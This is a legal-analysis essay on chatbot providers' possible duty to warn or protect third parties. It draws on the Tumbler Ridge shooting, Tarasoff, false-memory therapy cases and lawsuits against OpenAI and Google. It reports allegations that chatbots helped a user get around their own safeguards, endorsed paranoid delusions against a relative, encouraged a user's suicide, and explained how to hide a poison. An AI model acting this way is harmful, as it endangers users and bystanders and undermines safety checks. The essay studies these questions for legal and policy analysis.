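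In 2025 OpenAI set up a new alert system after a soldier used ChatGPT to plan an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that an OpenAI investigator found the soldier's questions about explosives only after the police named him. That June, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in northern British Columbia whose conversations were about gun violence. OpenAI considered reporting her, decided that she had no imminent and credible plan to hurt anyone, and banned the account. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

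On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the B.C. government (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The apology does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty, because people can regret not making a call that the law never required.

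OpenAI does not dispute the flag, the ban or its decision not to call the police, but the parties dispute how it reached that decision. According to the complaints described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The complaints allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, and that Altman approved.

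Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. Whether the investigators had recommended a referral matters more to the legal argument than Lehane's role, but Kwon did not address it in the remarks Bond quotes. British Columbia makes a similar allegation about a rejected recommendation, but it relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has tested any of these accounts.

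Other allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote. The Canadian Press cites Mother Jones reports that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute", suggested improvements to it, and advised her on getting around ChatGPT's own safeguards. If those reports are right, the victims could base their case on a harmful act as well as on OpenAI's silence.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California in April 2026. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued on September 2. British Columbia sued on September 21, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province wants compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

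OpenAI has moved to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the suits raise questions of that province's law, according to Weichel. The California court has apparently not yet ruled on the motions or on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. But on December 3 Judge Corley refused to keep all the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province had complained in September that OpenAI would not share the logs.

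The comparison with therapists depends heavily on which court hears the case. *Tarasoff* does not bind a Canadian judge, and *Smith v. Jones* allows a professional to break a confidence but does not require it. A Californian judge could also apply British Columbia's law to a shooting that happened there. So the best-known case about a chatbot provider's silence may end without a ruling on whether *Tarasoff* applies to chatbots.

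### From the therapist's office to the chat window

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has made the most developed argument for giving AI providers a clinician-style duty to protect. She points out that people tell chatbots about their relationships, their mental health and sometimes their violent thoughts, and that most providers already run software that looks for danger. Lior reads *Tarasoff* as imposing a duty on someone who has special knowledge of a threat through a relationship with the person who poses it. On that reading, a provider whose staff have read a user's violent plans is in much the same position as the therapist in that case.

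Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told the New York Times that a search for "how to bomb" is hard to interpret, whereas a conversation with a chatbot contains much more information. But he conceded that novelists, fantasists and researchers testing the chatbot can all sound dangerous.

The next step in the argument is that the provider can do something useful at an expense that is trivial compared with a life. It can restrict the account, call the police or alert an emergency contact, and OpenAI already does some of this voluntarily. But a mistaken report can also harm the person reported. OpenAI said it did not report threats that might turn out to be nothing partly because a police interview can be distressing. Marple suspected that OpenAI also had another reason, because a report would force it to share evidence of how its product might have made matters worse.

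Lior's third step is about confidentiality. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise that treatment depends on, and the *Tarasoff* judges had to justify that. A chatbot provider has made a weaker promise. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and courts and legislatures have mostly not adopted the proposal to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Older laws on electronic communications restrict disclosure, but The Star notes that they make an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the main law of this kind, the Stored Communications Act, applies to ChatGPT.

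If the law lets a provider call the police, the provider has one less excuse for silence, but that doesn't mean the law requires the call. Users also still have an interest in privacy, even though Congress has failed to protect it. Lior acknowledges that critics see the weak privacy rules as a failure of the law, but argues that they may help public safety in this setting. A new privacy statute could remove that benefit.

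Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, has suggested an argument for a duty to protect that does not depend on weak privacy law. Altman had suggested that conversations with AI tools might get the same kind of protection as conversations with therapists. Calo replied that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has to warn that person, and he wondered whether the same duty might be appropriate for chatbots "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, 2026).

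Calo raised this as a question, not a proposed rule, but a company that asks for the therapist's privilege will find it hard to refuse the exception that comes with it. The condition he attached may fit Tumbler Ridge, because Judge Corley wrote that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with mental health issues.

*Should AI Psychotherapy App Marketers Have a Tarasoff Duty?* argues that they should when their apps take a therapist's place. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, discusses the article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*. He is sceptical of *Tarasoff* itself but finds the argument legally plausible, because judges created the therapist's duty and could interpret it to cover an app that does similar work.

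The comparison with a therapist is closest for products such as Wysa, because their makers sell something like therapy. Mental health professionals helped to design Wysa, and *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* distinguishes it from other kinds of AI therapy. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost everything, so it has much less reason to expect a court to treat it as a therapist.

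Volokh worries about where such reasoning would stop. If an app must report its user, perhaps a car must report a driver who seems drunk, or a smart speaker must report a suspicious question. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a narrower rule that would avoid most of this. The duty would arise only after a system had flagged a user's behaviour and people had reviewed it, and it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. A report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, similarly proposes human-reviewed referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats, with no general duty to monitor. Providers would also have to disclose and follow a policy for escalating such threats.

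Another advantage, according to Lior, is that courts could put off the hard question of whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a form of media, and instead ask whether the company knew someone was in danger and did enough about it.

### Thirty-eight flags

Lior also applies her argument to *Gavalas v. Google*. Jonathan Gavalas, a young man from Florida, killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google the following March. He alleged that his son had been in a romantic relationship with the company's Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini had encouraged him to die so that the two could "be together". According to the complaint, Gavalas's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives and a video in which he cried and declared his love for the chatbot.

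If that is true, it is hard to defend. But the father's claim is derivative, so a win would not settle what Google owes to outsiders. The number of flags is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because "sensitive content" could cover many things besides danger, and Lior's account does not establish that anyone at Google read the conversations.

That creates a problem for her proposal, because under the narrower rule she published in May, 38 automated flags that nobody read would trigger no duty. To cover Gavalas, she would have to make providers responsible for flags they ignored, which is reasonable but goes further than the duty she recommends.

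### Does the provider have a special relationship?

Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a claimant who alleges only a failure to protect must first identify a special relationship or some other source of duty. OpenAI has denied having a duty to warn in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

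A duty to protect can rest on a relationship with the victim. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), the leading recent example, a student stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. University staff had known the attacker was hearing voices. The California Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its students while they take part in classes and closely related activities. Students depend on the university for a safe place to learn, and the university has considerable control over that place. The court also noted that such relationships have defined boundaries and often benefit the party that owes the duty.

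A chatbot user's relationship with a provider partly resembles the one in *Regents*. He may depend on the chatbot for support, and the company sets the terms and profits from his use. But hundreds of millions of account holders are hardly a bounded group like the students in a laboratory. *Regents* therefore gives some help to someone in Gavalas's position, but very little to the students at Tumbler Ridge, who did not depend on OpenAI for anything.

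An outsider will usually have to base a claim on the provider's relationship with the dangerous user, as Tatiana Tarasoff's parents based theirs on the therapists' relationship with Poddar. The analogy with therapists is strong in some respects. Users return to the same chatbot for months and confide in it because they expect help, which gives the provider knowledge that neighbours and the police may lack. The *Volk* majority based a psychiatrist's duty on similar insight into a patient.

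The case is weaker on control. A therapist has accepted someone as a patient and can respond to danger with treatment, such as another appointment or a change of medication, or start the process of having the patient confined. OpenAI had not taken on Van Rootselaar's treatment and had no power to confine her. It could ban her, but the ban lasted only until she opened another account. A judge who reads *Brown*'s requirement of control strictly could reject the duty on that ground alone.

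But Poddar's therapists could not detain him either, and under *Volk* some means of influence is enough. A provider can influence a user by changing how the chatbot replies, which supporters of the duty tend to overlook. This may give the provider more influence over someone who talks to a chatbot every night than a psychiatrist has over a patient who comes a few times a year. It is unclear whether a Californian court would count this influence.

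Justice Clark's objection that warnings would ruin therapy is also weaker for chatbots, because they don't provide treatment. If a provider defends its users' privacy by stressing how much the conversations help them, it strengthens the comparison with a therapist.

A further difficulty is clinical judgement, because the employees who read flagged chats are not generally clinicians. They do have evidence to go on, though. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that deciding whether a threat is urgent involves finding out where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he seems to have the means to carry it out. A court could start to build a standard from practices like these, although Zadig opposes a legal duty to report. Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible.

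The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may not need a professional standard. If OpenAI's investigators concluded that the threat was credible, the company actually foresaw violence, and the case would satisfy even the narrow test that Justice Mosk preferred in *Tarasoff*. If they concluded that the user had no imminent plan, the plaintiffs would have to show that competent reviewers would have judged differently. The alleged recommendation matters because it could help show which conclusion the investigators reached.

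California's requirement that a victim be reasonably identifiable is another obstacle for the plaintiffs. It is unclear whether Van Rootselaar had named the school or any person in the conversations that OpenAI reviewed in June 2025. If she had not, the plaintiffs might be asking a court to impose a stricter duty on OpenAI than California imposes on therapists. They would have a stronger case under Washington's wider rule.

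A claimant could also try to avoid having to prove a special relationship by arguing that OpenAI started to help when it reviewed the account, and so had to help carefully. Courts usually require proof that the attempt increased the danger or that someone relied on it. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge is likely to have relied on a review they had not heard of. Now that OpenAI tells the public that it reports imminent threats, future victims may have a slightly better argument for reliance, but they would still have to show that someone took fewer precautions because of that statement.

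### The policy factors

Even if a court found a special relationship, it would then weigh the seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). California courts apply these factors to a category of conduct, so the result would bind other providers too. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a judge treats accounts that staff have reviewed as a separate category.

Foreseeability favours a duty when the provider has reviewed the account. Most people who write about violence never commit any, but a company can hardly call an attack unforeseeable if its trained staff read the conversation and found the threat credible. This factor could be weaker if such judgements are often wrong. Certainty of injury is established when people have been killed or wounded.

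The provider's conduct is less directly connected to the injury. The user decides to attack, and a call to the police helps only if they respond effectively. In Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. British Columbia's claim about "one telephone call" is a prediction about what the RCMP would have done. Still, a court would not reject a duty merely because a criminal intervened, since a duty to protect exists to prevent someone else's violence.

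Moral blame depends heavily on the disputed facts. Managers who overruled their own safety staff to avoid bad publicity would be seriously to blame. If the staff weighed the evidence honestly and judged the danger too remote to report, they would be much less to blame, even though the result was terrible. A court setting a rule for every provider should be wary of assuming the first version is typical.

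The policy of preventing future harm gives the duty moderate support. Fear of liability might make companies report threats they would otherwise keep to themselves. OpenAI has already changed its referral criteria without a court order, so a duty would probably have more effect on companies that have faced less public pressure.

Once someone has read the conversation, the provider has done the expensive part of the work, so the remaining burden is small. The consequences for the community are more serious, because a company that is liable for staying silent but not for reporting too much will report too much. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told the New York Times that police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. A rule that sends police to the homes of people who write disturbing things might also remind a judge of the tenant screening that the California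 Supreme Court refused to require of landlords.

The last factor is the availability and cost of insurance. OpenAI could probably insure against occasional claims or pay them itself. A small companion app might struggle, especially while insurers have so few past claims to base their prices on.

On balance, the factors give a court no compelling reason to reject a duty for reviewed accounts, if it limits the duty to serious threats and accepts reasonable judgements that turn out to be mistaken. Establishing the special relationship looks like the harder step.

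The same factors look very different when nobody at the provider has read the user's conversations. The Las Vegas soldier, for example, asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the blast, and OpenAI found the questions only afterwards. Any large provider can foresee that some of its users will hurt people, but it does not know which ones. The injuries are just as certain, but their connection to the provider's conduct is weaker, because the victim must prove that better monitoring would have found the conversation, that a reviewer would have recognised the danger, and that the police would have stopped the attack. A company that has never seen a threat is also less blameworthy than one that read it and did nothing.

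A duty to look for danger could prevent more attacks than a duty to act on what staff have already read. But it would require monitoring every user, and that burden would probably be the decisive argument against it. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could encourage surveillance and let governments collect and misuse private conversations. The cost of insurance would be even harder to estimate. A California court would probably refuse to impose a general duty to monitor, and supporters of the narrow proposal do not ask for one.

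If a duty begins when an employee reads a conversation, a company can avoid it by reading less. Lior acknowledges this, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the danger is well known. They might, but they would have to decide how many unread alerts amount to wilful blindness, and doing so would create a limited duty to look. The New York University proposal addresses the problem more directly because it would require a provider to follow its published escalation policy, so the provider could not simply stop looking.

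Neither version would help the father in the delusion case, because the software flagged nothing and even a careful reviewer might have thought the woman was frightened rather than dangerous.

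## The case for liability when a chatbot helps cause the harm

The father in the delusion case can blame the chatbot's replies, whatever the provider's staff knew. Supporters of liability for harmful acts think the provider should be liable for what its product said, even if it had no duty to watch for danger. The provider would then be unable to avoid liability by reading fewer conversations. This argument doesn't support a claim by the former girlfriend in the violence case, because the chatbot refused to help the man who attacked her.

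### When therapy injures a relative

People have sued because a relative's therapy injured them, usually by leading the patient to "remember" sexual abuse that had never happened. These cases are a closer precedent than *Tarasoff*, where nobody accused the therapists of making Poddar dangerous. As Behnke explains, the accused relative claims that the therapist carelessly helped to create, nurture or publicise the false memory. The court must then decide whether the therapist owed a duty to someone who was not a patient.

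The Utah Supreme Court gave one of the most detailed answers in *Mower v. Baird* (2018). The case reached the court before any trial, so the judges took the account of the father, Thomas Mower, as true. In March 2011 his wife began taking their four-year-old daughter to a children's therapy centre without telling him. By the end of the first assessment, the girl's social worker, Nancy Baird, had allegedly assumed that Mower had sexually abused his daughter. Baird called the state's child protection agency, which told her she did not yet have enough information for a report and asked her to gather more.

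Under professional guidelines, Baird should have stopped the therapy and left the questioning to a trained forensic interviewer. Instead she continued until October 2012, acting as both therapist and investigator. She repeatedly asked the girl questions designed to confirm the abuse, which can make a small child confuse what she has heard with what she has experienced. She did not record the early sessions electronically, and she disregarded the results of standardised tests.

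Mower learned about the therapy from his wife's divorce papers. The agency, relying partly on Baird's interviews, classed the abuse allegations as "supported". After he challenged that finding in juvenile court, the agency changed it to "unsupported" and the court found the allegations unsubstantiated. He then sued Baird and the centre. The trial judge dismissed the suit, holding that therapists owe no duty to a suspected abuser when they treat the alleged victim.

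The supreme court reversed that decision, using five factors from its earlier ruling in *B.R. v. West* (2012). In that case, a man had shot his wife dead while taking a combination of drugs that a nurse practitioner had prescribed, and the couple's children sued. The defendants argued that they owed no duty to a non-patient unless they had custody or control of the patient, or knew that he was a danger to particular people. The court sided with the children because prescribing a drug is an act, and a claimant has to show that kind of special relationship only when a clinician fails to act. Because *West* concerned a patient's violence, it may be even more useful than *Mower* to someone attacked by a chatbot user.

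Two of Utah's factors, whether the defendant acted or failed to act and the legal relationship between the parties, can create a duty. The other three can remove or limit that duty, and they are whether that general kind of harm was foreseeable, which party was better placed to prevent it, and other public policy considerations.

The judges easily resolved the first factor because Baird had used improper techniques on the child. They also thought it foreseeable that a false accusation could get a parent physically hurt, and cited two criminal cases in which people had shot men accused of abusing a relative. If the "abuse" exists only because of what happened in therapy, the therapist is best placed to prevent the harm, since she alone chooses the methods.

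The court narrowed the duty for policy reasons. According to Justia's summary of *Mower v. Children’s Center*, a therapist treating a child must refrain from *recklessly* giving rise to false memories or false allegations that the parent who sues committed sexual abuse. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The therapist must have departed significantly from the care she already owed the patient, and the parent must prove that the accusation is false. A parent who meets this standard may recover for severe emotional distress as well as physical injury.

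The court sent Mower's case back without deciding whether Baird was liable. It did the same with a companion case, in which a mother had lost visits with her children for several years, according to Justia's *Smith v. Robinson* (2018). The judges also stressed that only wrongly accused parents could use the new rule, not everyone whose relationship with a patient had deteriorated during therapy, so it would not help the wife in the marriage case.

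### Divided loyalty

Other courts disagree about such claims. In *Ramona v. Isabella* (1994), a California jury awarded about half a million dollars to Gary Ramona, whose adult daughter had come to believe during treatment for bulimia that he had raped her as a child. Her treatment had included an interview under sodium amytal, a sedative once promoted as a truth drug. Jury verdicts do not bind later courts, and five years later, in *Trear v. Sills*, a California appeal court held that a therapist owes no duty to an adult patient's parent over supposedly false memories, although it acknowledged the "damning horror" of a false accusation. The clinical analogy is therefore weakest in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending.

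New Hampshire's supreme court recognised a duty in *Hungerford v. Jones* (1998), where a therapist had treated an adult woman who accused her father. The duty applies to therapists who publicise an accusation against a parent or encourage the patient to do so. Michigan's court of appeals went further in *Roberts v. Salmi* (2014). Plunkett Cooney's *Appellate Court Ruling may Lead to Increased Liability Against Mental Health Professionals* reports that the parents had found a therapist for their 19-year-old daughter after learning that a family friend had behaved improperly with her. During treatment she came to believe that her father had abused her too. The court held that therapists must take care not to produce false memories of abuse, whether or not anyone publicises them. But it would not hold a therapist liable for a technique that a reasonable colleague would have used.

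The highest courts of Illinois, Connecticut, Maine and Pennsylvania have refused to impose such a duty. In *Doe v. McKay* (1998), another father's suit over his adult daughter's therapy, the Illinois court reasoned that a therapist should be loyal to the patient alone. It worried that a therapist who feared a lawsuit from the person her patient was accusing might avoid the subject or choose a safer but less effective treatment, which would harm the patient.

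The Utah judges replied that a false memory of abuse injures the patient as well as the parent, so their interests coincide. A parent can win only when they coincide, because he has to prove that the accusation was false. The duty adds nothing to the standard of care, because a therapist who treats the patient competently has already satisfied it. As for the effect on treatment, the court rejected as "facile" the idea that people will do useful work only if they may do it recklessly. It thought protective orders and changes to privacy law could deal with confidentiality.

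This is a good answer for cases that end up in court, but a therapist treating a child does not yet know whether the accusation is true. A rule that makes therapists cautious will also affect children whose fathers did abuse them. The court partly accepted this objection, so it required recklessness for liability.

A chatbot faces the same uncertainty. Some people who say that a relative is poisoning them are right, and some abusers tell their victims that they are imagining things. If a provider trained its chatbot to treat every such user as deluded, it would protect innocent fathers but harm women in real danger. But a chatbot can decline to confirm a suspicion without calling it false. It could have told the daughter in the delusion case that shopping receipts prove nothing either way, that a doctor can test for poison, and that she should stay somewhere else if she feels unsafe. That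 answer would suit a deluded user, a real victim and an innocent father equally well. A duty not to endorse accusations that the chatbot cannot check therefore divides a provider's loyalty much less than a duty to report users to the police does.

### The suits over Suzanne Adams's death

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker. In August 2025 he beat and strangled her and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December (Fortune, 2025). The estate alleges that ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother, who had never used the chatbot.

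According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was "100% being monitored and targeted". When he noticed a printer in his mother's home blinking as he walked past, ChatGPT allegedly concluded that the printer was tracking his movements. It suggested that his mother either was a conspirator protecting the device or had been conditioned to leave it on, TechBriefly (2025) reports. ChatGPT also told him to trust nobody else, according to Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges*.

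If these quotations are accurate and fair, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that ChatGPT merely repeated Soelberg's own ideas. He mentioned a blinking light, and the chatbot offered a theory in which his mother was part of the plot. But the chats Soelberg posted online do not show him discussing killing her. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history.

The estate's claim is easier than Mower's in one way, because Adams died and her estate does not need a special rule for emotional distress. But it is harder in another, because Soelberg was 56 and may already have been suspicious of his mother, whereas Mower's daughter was four and, on his account, got the false belief from her therapist. In Behnke's terms, ChatGPT may have nurtured the belief without creating it. *Mower* does not clearly settle that situation, although *B.R. v. West* suggests that someone who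 makes an existing danger worse by an affirmative act can also owe a duty.

A court that borrowed *Mower*'s standard would also want evidence of recklessness. The estate alleges that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, and instructed the model not to challenge false premises. Proof that managers did this despite warnings from their own staff would come close to showing recklessness. OpenAI knew by April 2025 that the model could be too agreeable, because it withdrew an update that month over the problem. But the withdrawal also suggests that the company took the problem seriously. When the suit began, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

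Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court on December 29. Daily Journal (2026) reports that both estates are suing for strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, the federal case over his suicide and the state case over his mother's killing. The same conversations have therefore led to claims on behalf of both a user and a third party.

OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state case. He refused on April 13, 2026, and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. His ruling concerned which court should go first and did not address OpenAI's liability. California has grouped other suits against the company into a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, number 5431, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to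 a San Francisco* reports that families there are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The state court has apparently not yet decided whether the company owed Adams a duty.

### The North Carolina husband

James Gates sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 5, 2026. He believes his wife tried to poison him as their marriage was ending. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* gives the fullest account of his allegations. His wife used ChatGPT for work and household questions before asking it about the marriage. ChatGPT allegedly reinforced her growing belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing.

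She later asked about oleander, a poisonous garden plant, and said that her husband might be feeding it to her. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, the chatbot answered that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". In September 2025, some months after falling violently ill, Gates found a handwritten list of substances and doses, some marked "lethal", with a reminder at the top to clear her conversations.

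The complaint combines two theories, that the chatbot gave the wife a false reason to fear her husband, as in the Adams case, and that it gave her practical help. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports an allegation that it drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports nine causes of action against OpenAI and Altman. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

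Gates must first prove that someone poisoned him. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal case, so the dropped charges do not defeat his claim, but he must still connect his illness to a poison and the poison to her conversations. OpenAI has said it banned the user and gave information to the police. It has not yet had to answer the complaint in detail.

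The oleander questions also show why a provider might want some protection for honest mistakes. A woman who fears poisoning has good reason to ask about symptoms and whether a laboratory can detect the substance, but much less reason to ask how to hide it. A careful provider could train its chatbot to answer the first kind of question and send her to a doctor for the rest, but it would sometimes misjudge which questions to answer.

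A third suit, from April 2026, resembles *Hungerford*. A woman says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false reports in a clinical style, describing her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her argument that he could not otherwise have produced such authoritative-looking documents so fast. The New Hampshire duty covers a therapist who publicises an accusation or encourages the patient to publicise it. Her case would fit that rule best if the chatbot had urged him to circulate the reports. If it only wrote what he asked for, it was more like a word processor, though one that could make his accusations sound clinical.

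### Product liability to bystanders

These claimants can argue from product liability law instead of from the duties of therapists. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must generally pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. In California, this rule protects bystanders as well as buyers. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), part of a car's drive shaft apparently came loose and the car hit an oncoming one. The state's supreme court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than buyers, who can choose and inspect what they buy.

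That reasoning helps Adams's estate a good deal. Adams did not choose ChatGPT, could not read its replies to her son and could not have known that it had portrayed her as a conspirator. If ChatGPT is a product and its design was defective, her estate does not need to show that OpenAI had a relationship with her or control over her son.

A claimant in California can prove a design defect in two ways. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's suicide that makes this argument among others. The second is to show that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. That would depend largely on whether OpenAI could have built a chatbot that was still useful but less likely to endorse a delusion. OpenAI's report that retraining improved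 ChatGPT's replies to users in distress would help prove that it could have. California courts admit evidence of later improvements like this in strict liability cases, though not to prove negligence.

The estates also say that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's risks. This claim is about a product warning, like the label on a ladder, rather than a warning to a victim under *Tarasoff*. It seems the weaker claim for a third party, because a notice that ChatGPT can reinforce false beliefs would have gone to Soelberg, who was allegedly being told to trust only ChatGPT, and his mother would never have seen it.

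A product claim calls for the provider to change what the chatbot says to everyone. It does not require employees to read conversations or report users, so it avoids most of the privacy problems of a duty to protect. It also covers users whom no filter has flagged. However, a successful claim could affect millions of harmless conversations, since a provider cannot retrain the model only for people who are about to become violent.

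OpenAI's first defence is that ChatGPT is not a product. National Law Review reports that the company calls it a "software based service" in the coordinated Californian cases, and that this argument could decide the product claims if a court accepts it. But in the leading ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let the design-defect claim over a 14-year-old's suicide continue in May 2025. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), she rejected the argument that software can never be a product. The court later refused to certify an early appeal, so no higher court has reviewed that decision.

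The Florida judge, however, treated the app as a product only where the claim concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas or expressions in it. Courts have long drawn a similar line for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeal court held that the information in the book was not a product. A missing age check is fairly easy to classify as a defect in an app, but the defect in the Adams case is a tendency to agree, which can be observed only by reading what the chatbot wrote. Her estate will argue that OpenAI built that tendency into the chatbot during training, and OpenAI will probably reply that the claim is about the chatbot's words.

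### Causation through a user's crime

Courts will consider that Soelberg himself killed his mother, but a later crime does not automatically release an earlier wrongdoer from liability. The unsecured truck in the case Justice Kruger discussed is an example. The usual question is whether the crime was foreseeable. If violence by deluded users is one of the risks that make a chatbot's design unsafe, a provider can hardly call that violence unforeseeable.

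It is harder to show that the chatbot made a difference. Under California's usual test, its conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but need not have been the only one. The estate would have to persuade a jury that Soelberg would probably not have killed his mother if ChatGPT had questioned his beliefs. Paranoid people attacked relatives long before chatbots existed, and many users receive flattering answers without hurting anyone.

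Claimants may at least have better evidence than the parents in the false-memory cases. Baird failed to record the most important sessions, so nobody could later establish exactly what she had asked. A chat log preserves every message with its date. An expert could trace when the printer, or the mother, first became part of the delusion and whether the user or the chatbot introduced the idea. That would not prove what would have happened without the chatbot, but it could distinguish a user whose beliefs grew with each reply from one who arrived with a plan.

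Practical help raises a different causal question, which is whether the user could easily have found the same help elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting on where and when he would find the most victims, and on his gun and ammunition. Two people died. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual replies from widely available public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. If the gunman could have found the same facts in a few minutes, OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the chatbot changed little. The argument is weaker if ChatGPT put scattered facts together into advice for his purpose. It also does not help OpenAI in the Adams case, because no public source contained the claim that Suzanne Adams was using a printer to spy on her son.

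### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually cannot sue a social network over a user's post. It does not protect a service from liability for content the service helped to create or develop. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the law does not seem to cover them, and according to National Law Review, it is highly unlikely to shield AI companies.

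A provider could still argue that a chatbot merely rearranges its training data and the user's own words. This might work where the chatbot quotes a web page, but it would be hard to sustain for the printer theory, which ChatGPT alone appears to have written. Claimants can also avoid the statute by challenging the provider's own choices. Mondaq, writing from the defence side, notes that courts in the social media litigation have distinguished claims about other people's content, which the statute bars, from claims about a platform's design or its failure to warn.

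Free speech is a more serious obstacle. Slides from George Mason University (2026) show that Character Technologies put the First Amendment first in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the defence "at least for now". She was not prepared to hold so early in the case that a chatbot's output is speech. Another court could easily disagree, because users have an interest in receiving information whether or not a person wrote it.

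Even protected speech can lead to liability, as California's supreme court held in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station broadcast clues to the location of a disc jockey driving around the city and offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one killed Ronald Weirum, who had nothing to do with the contest, by forcing him off the road. The station said it had no duty to control its listeners, but the court held that the claim concerned the danger the station had created. The court dismissed the free-speech defence briefly, saying that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

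Later California courts have read *Weirum* narrowly. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a group of minors sexually assaulted a nine-year-old girl, allegedly copying a scene in a television film. She lost her suit because the film was not incitement, which in constitutional law means speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent unlawful action. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents lost a suit over the suicide of their son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The courts distinguished *Weirum* because the station in that case had repeatedly urged its listeners, live, to do something dangerous.

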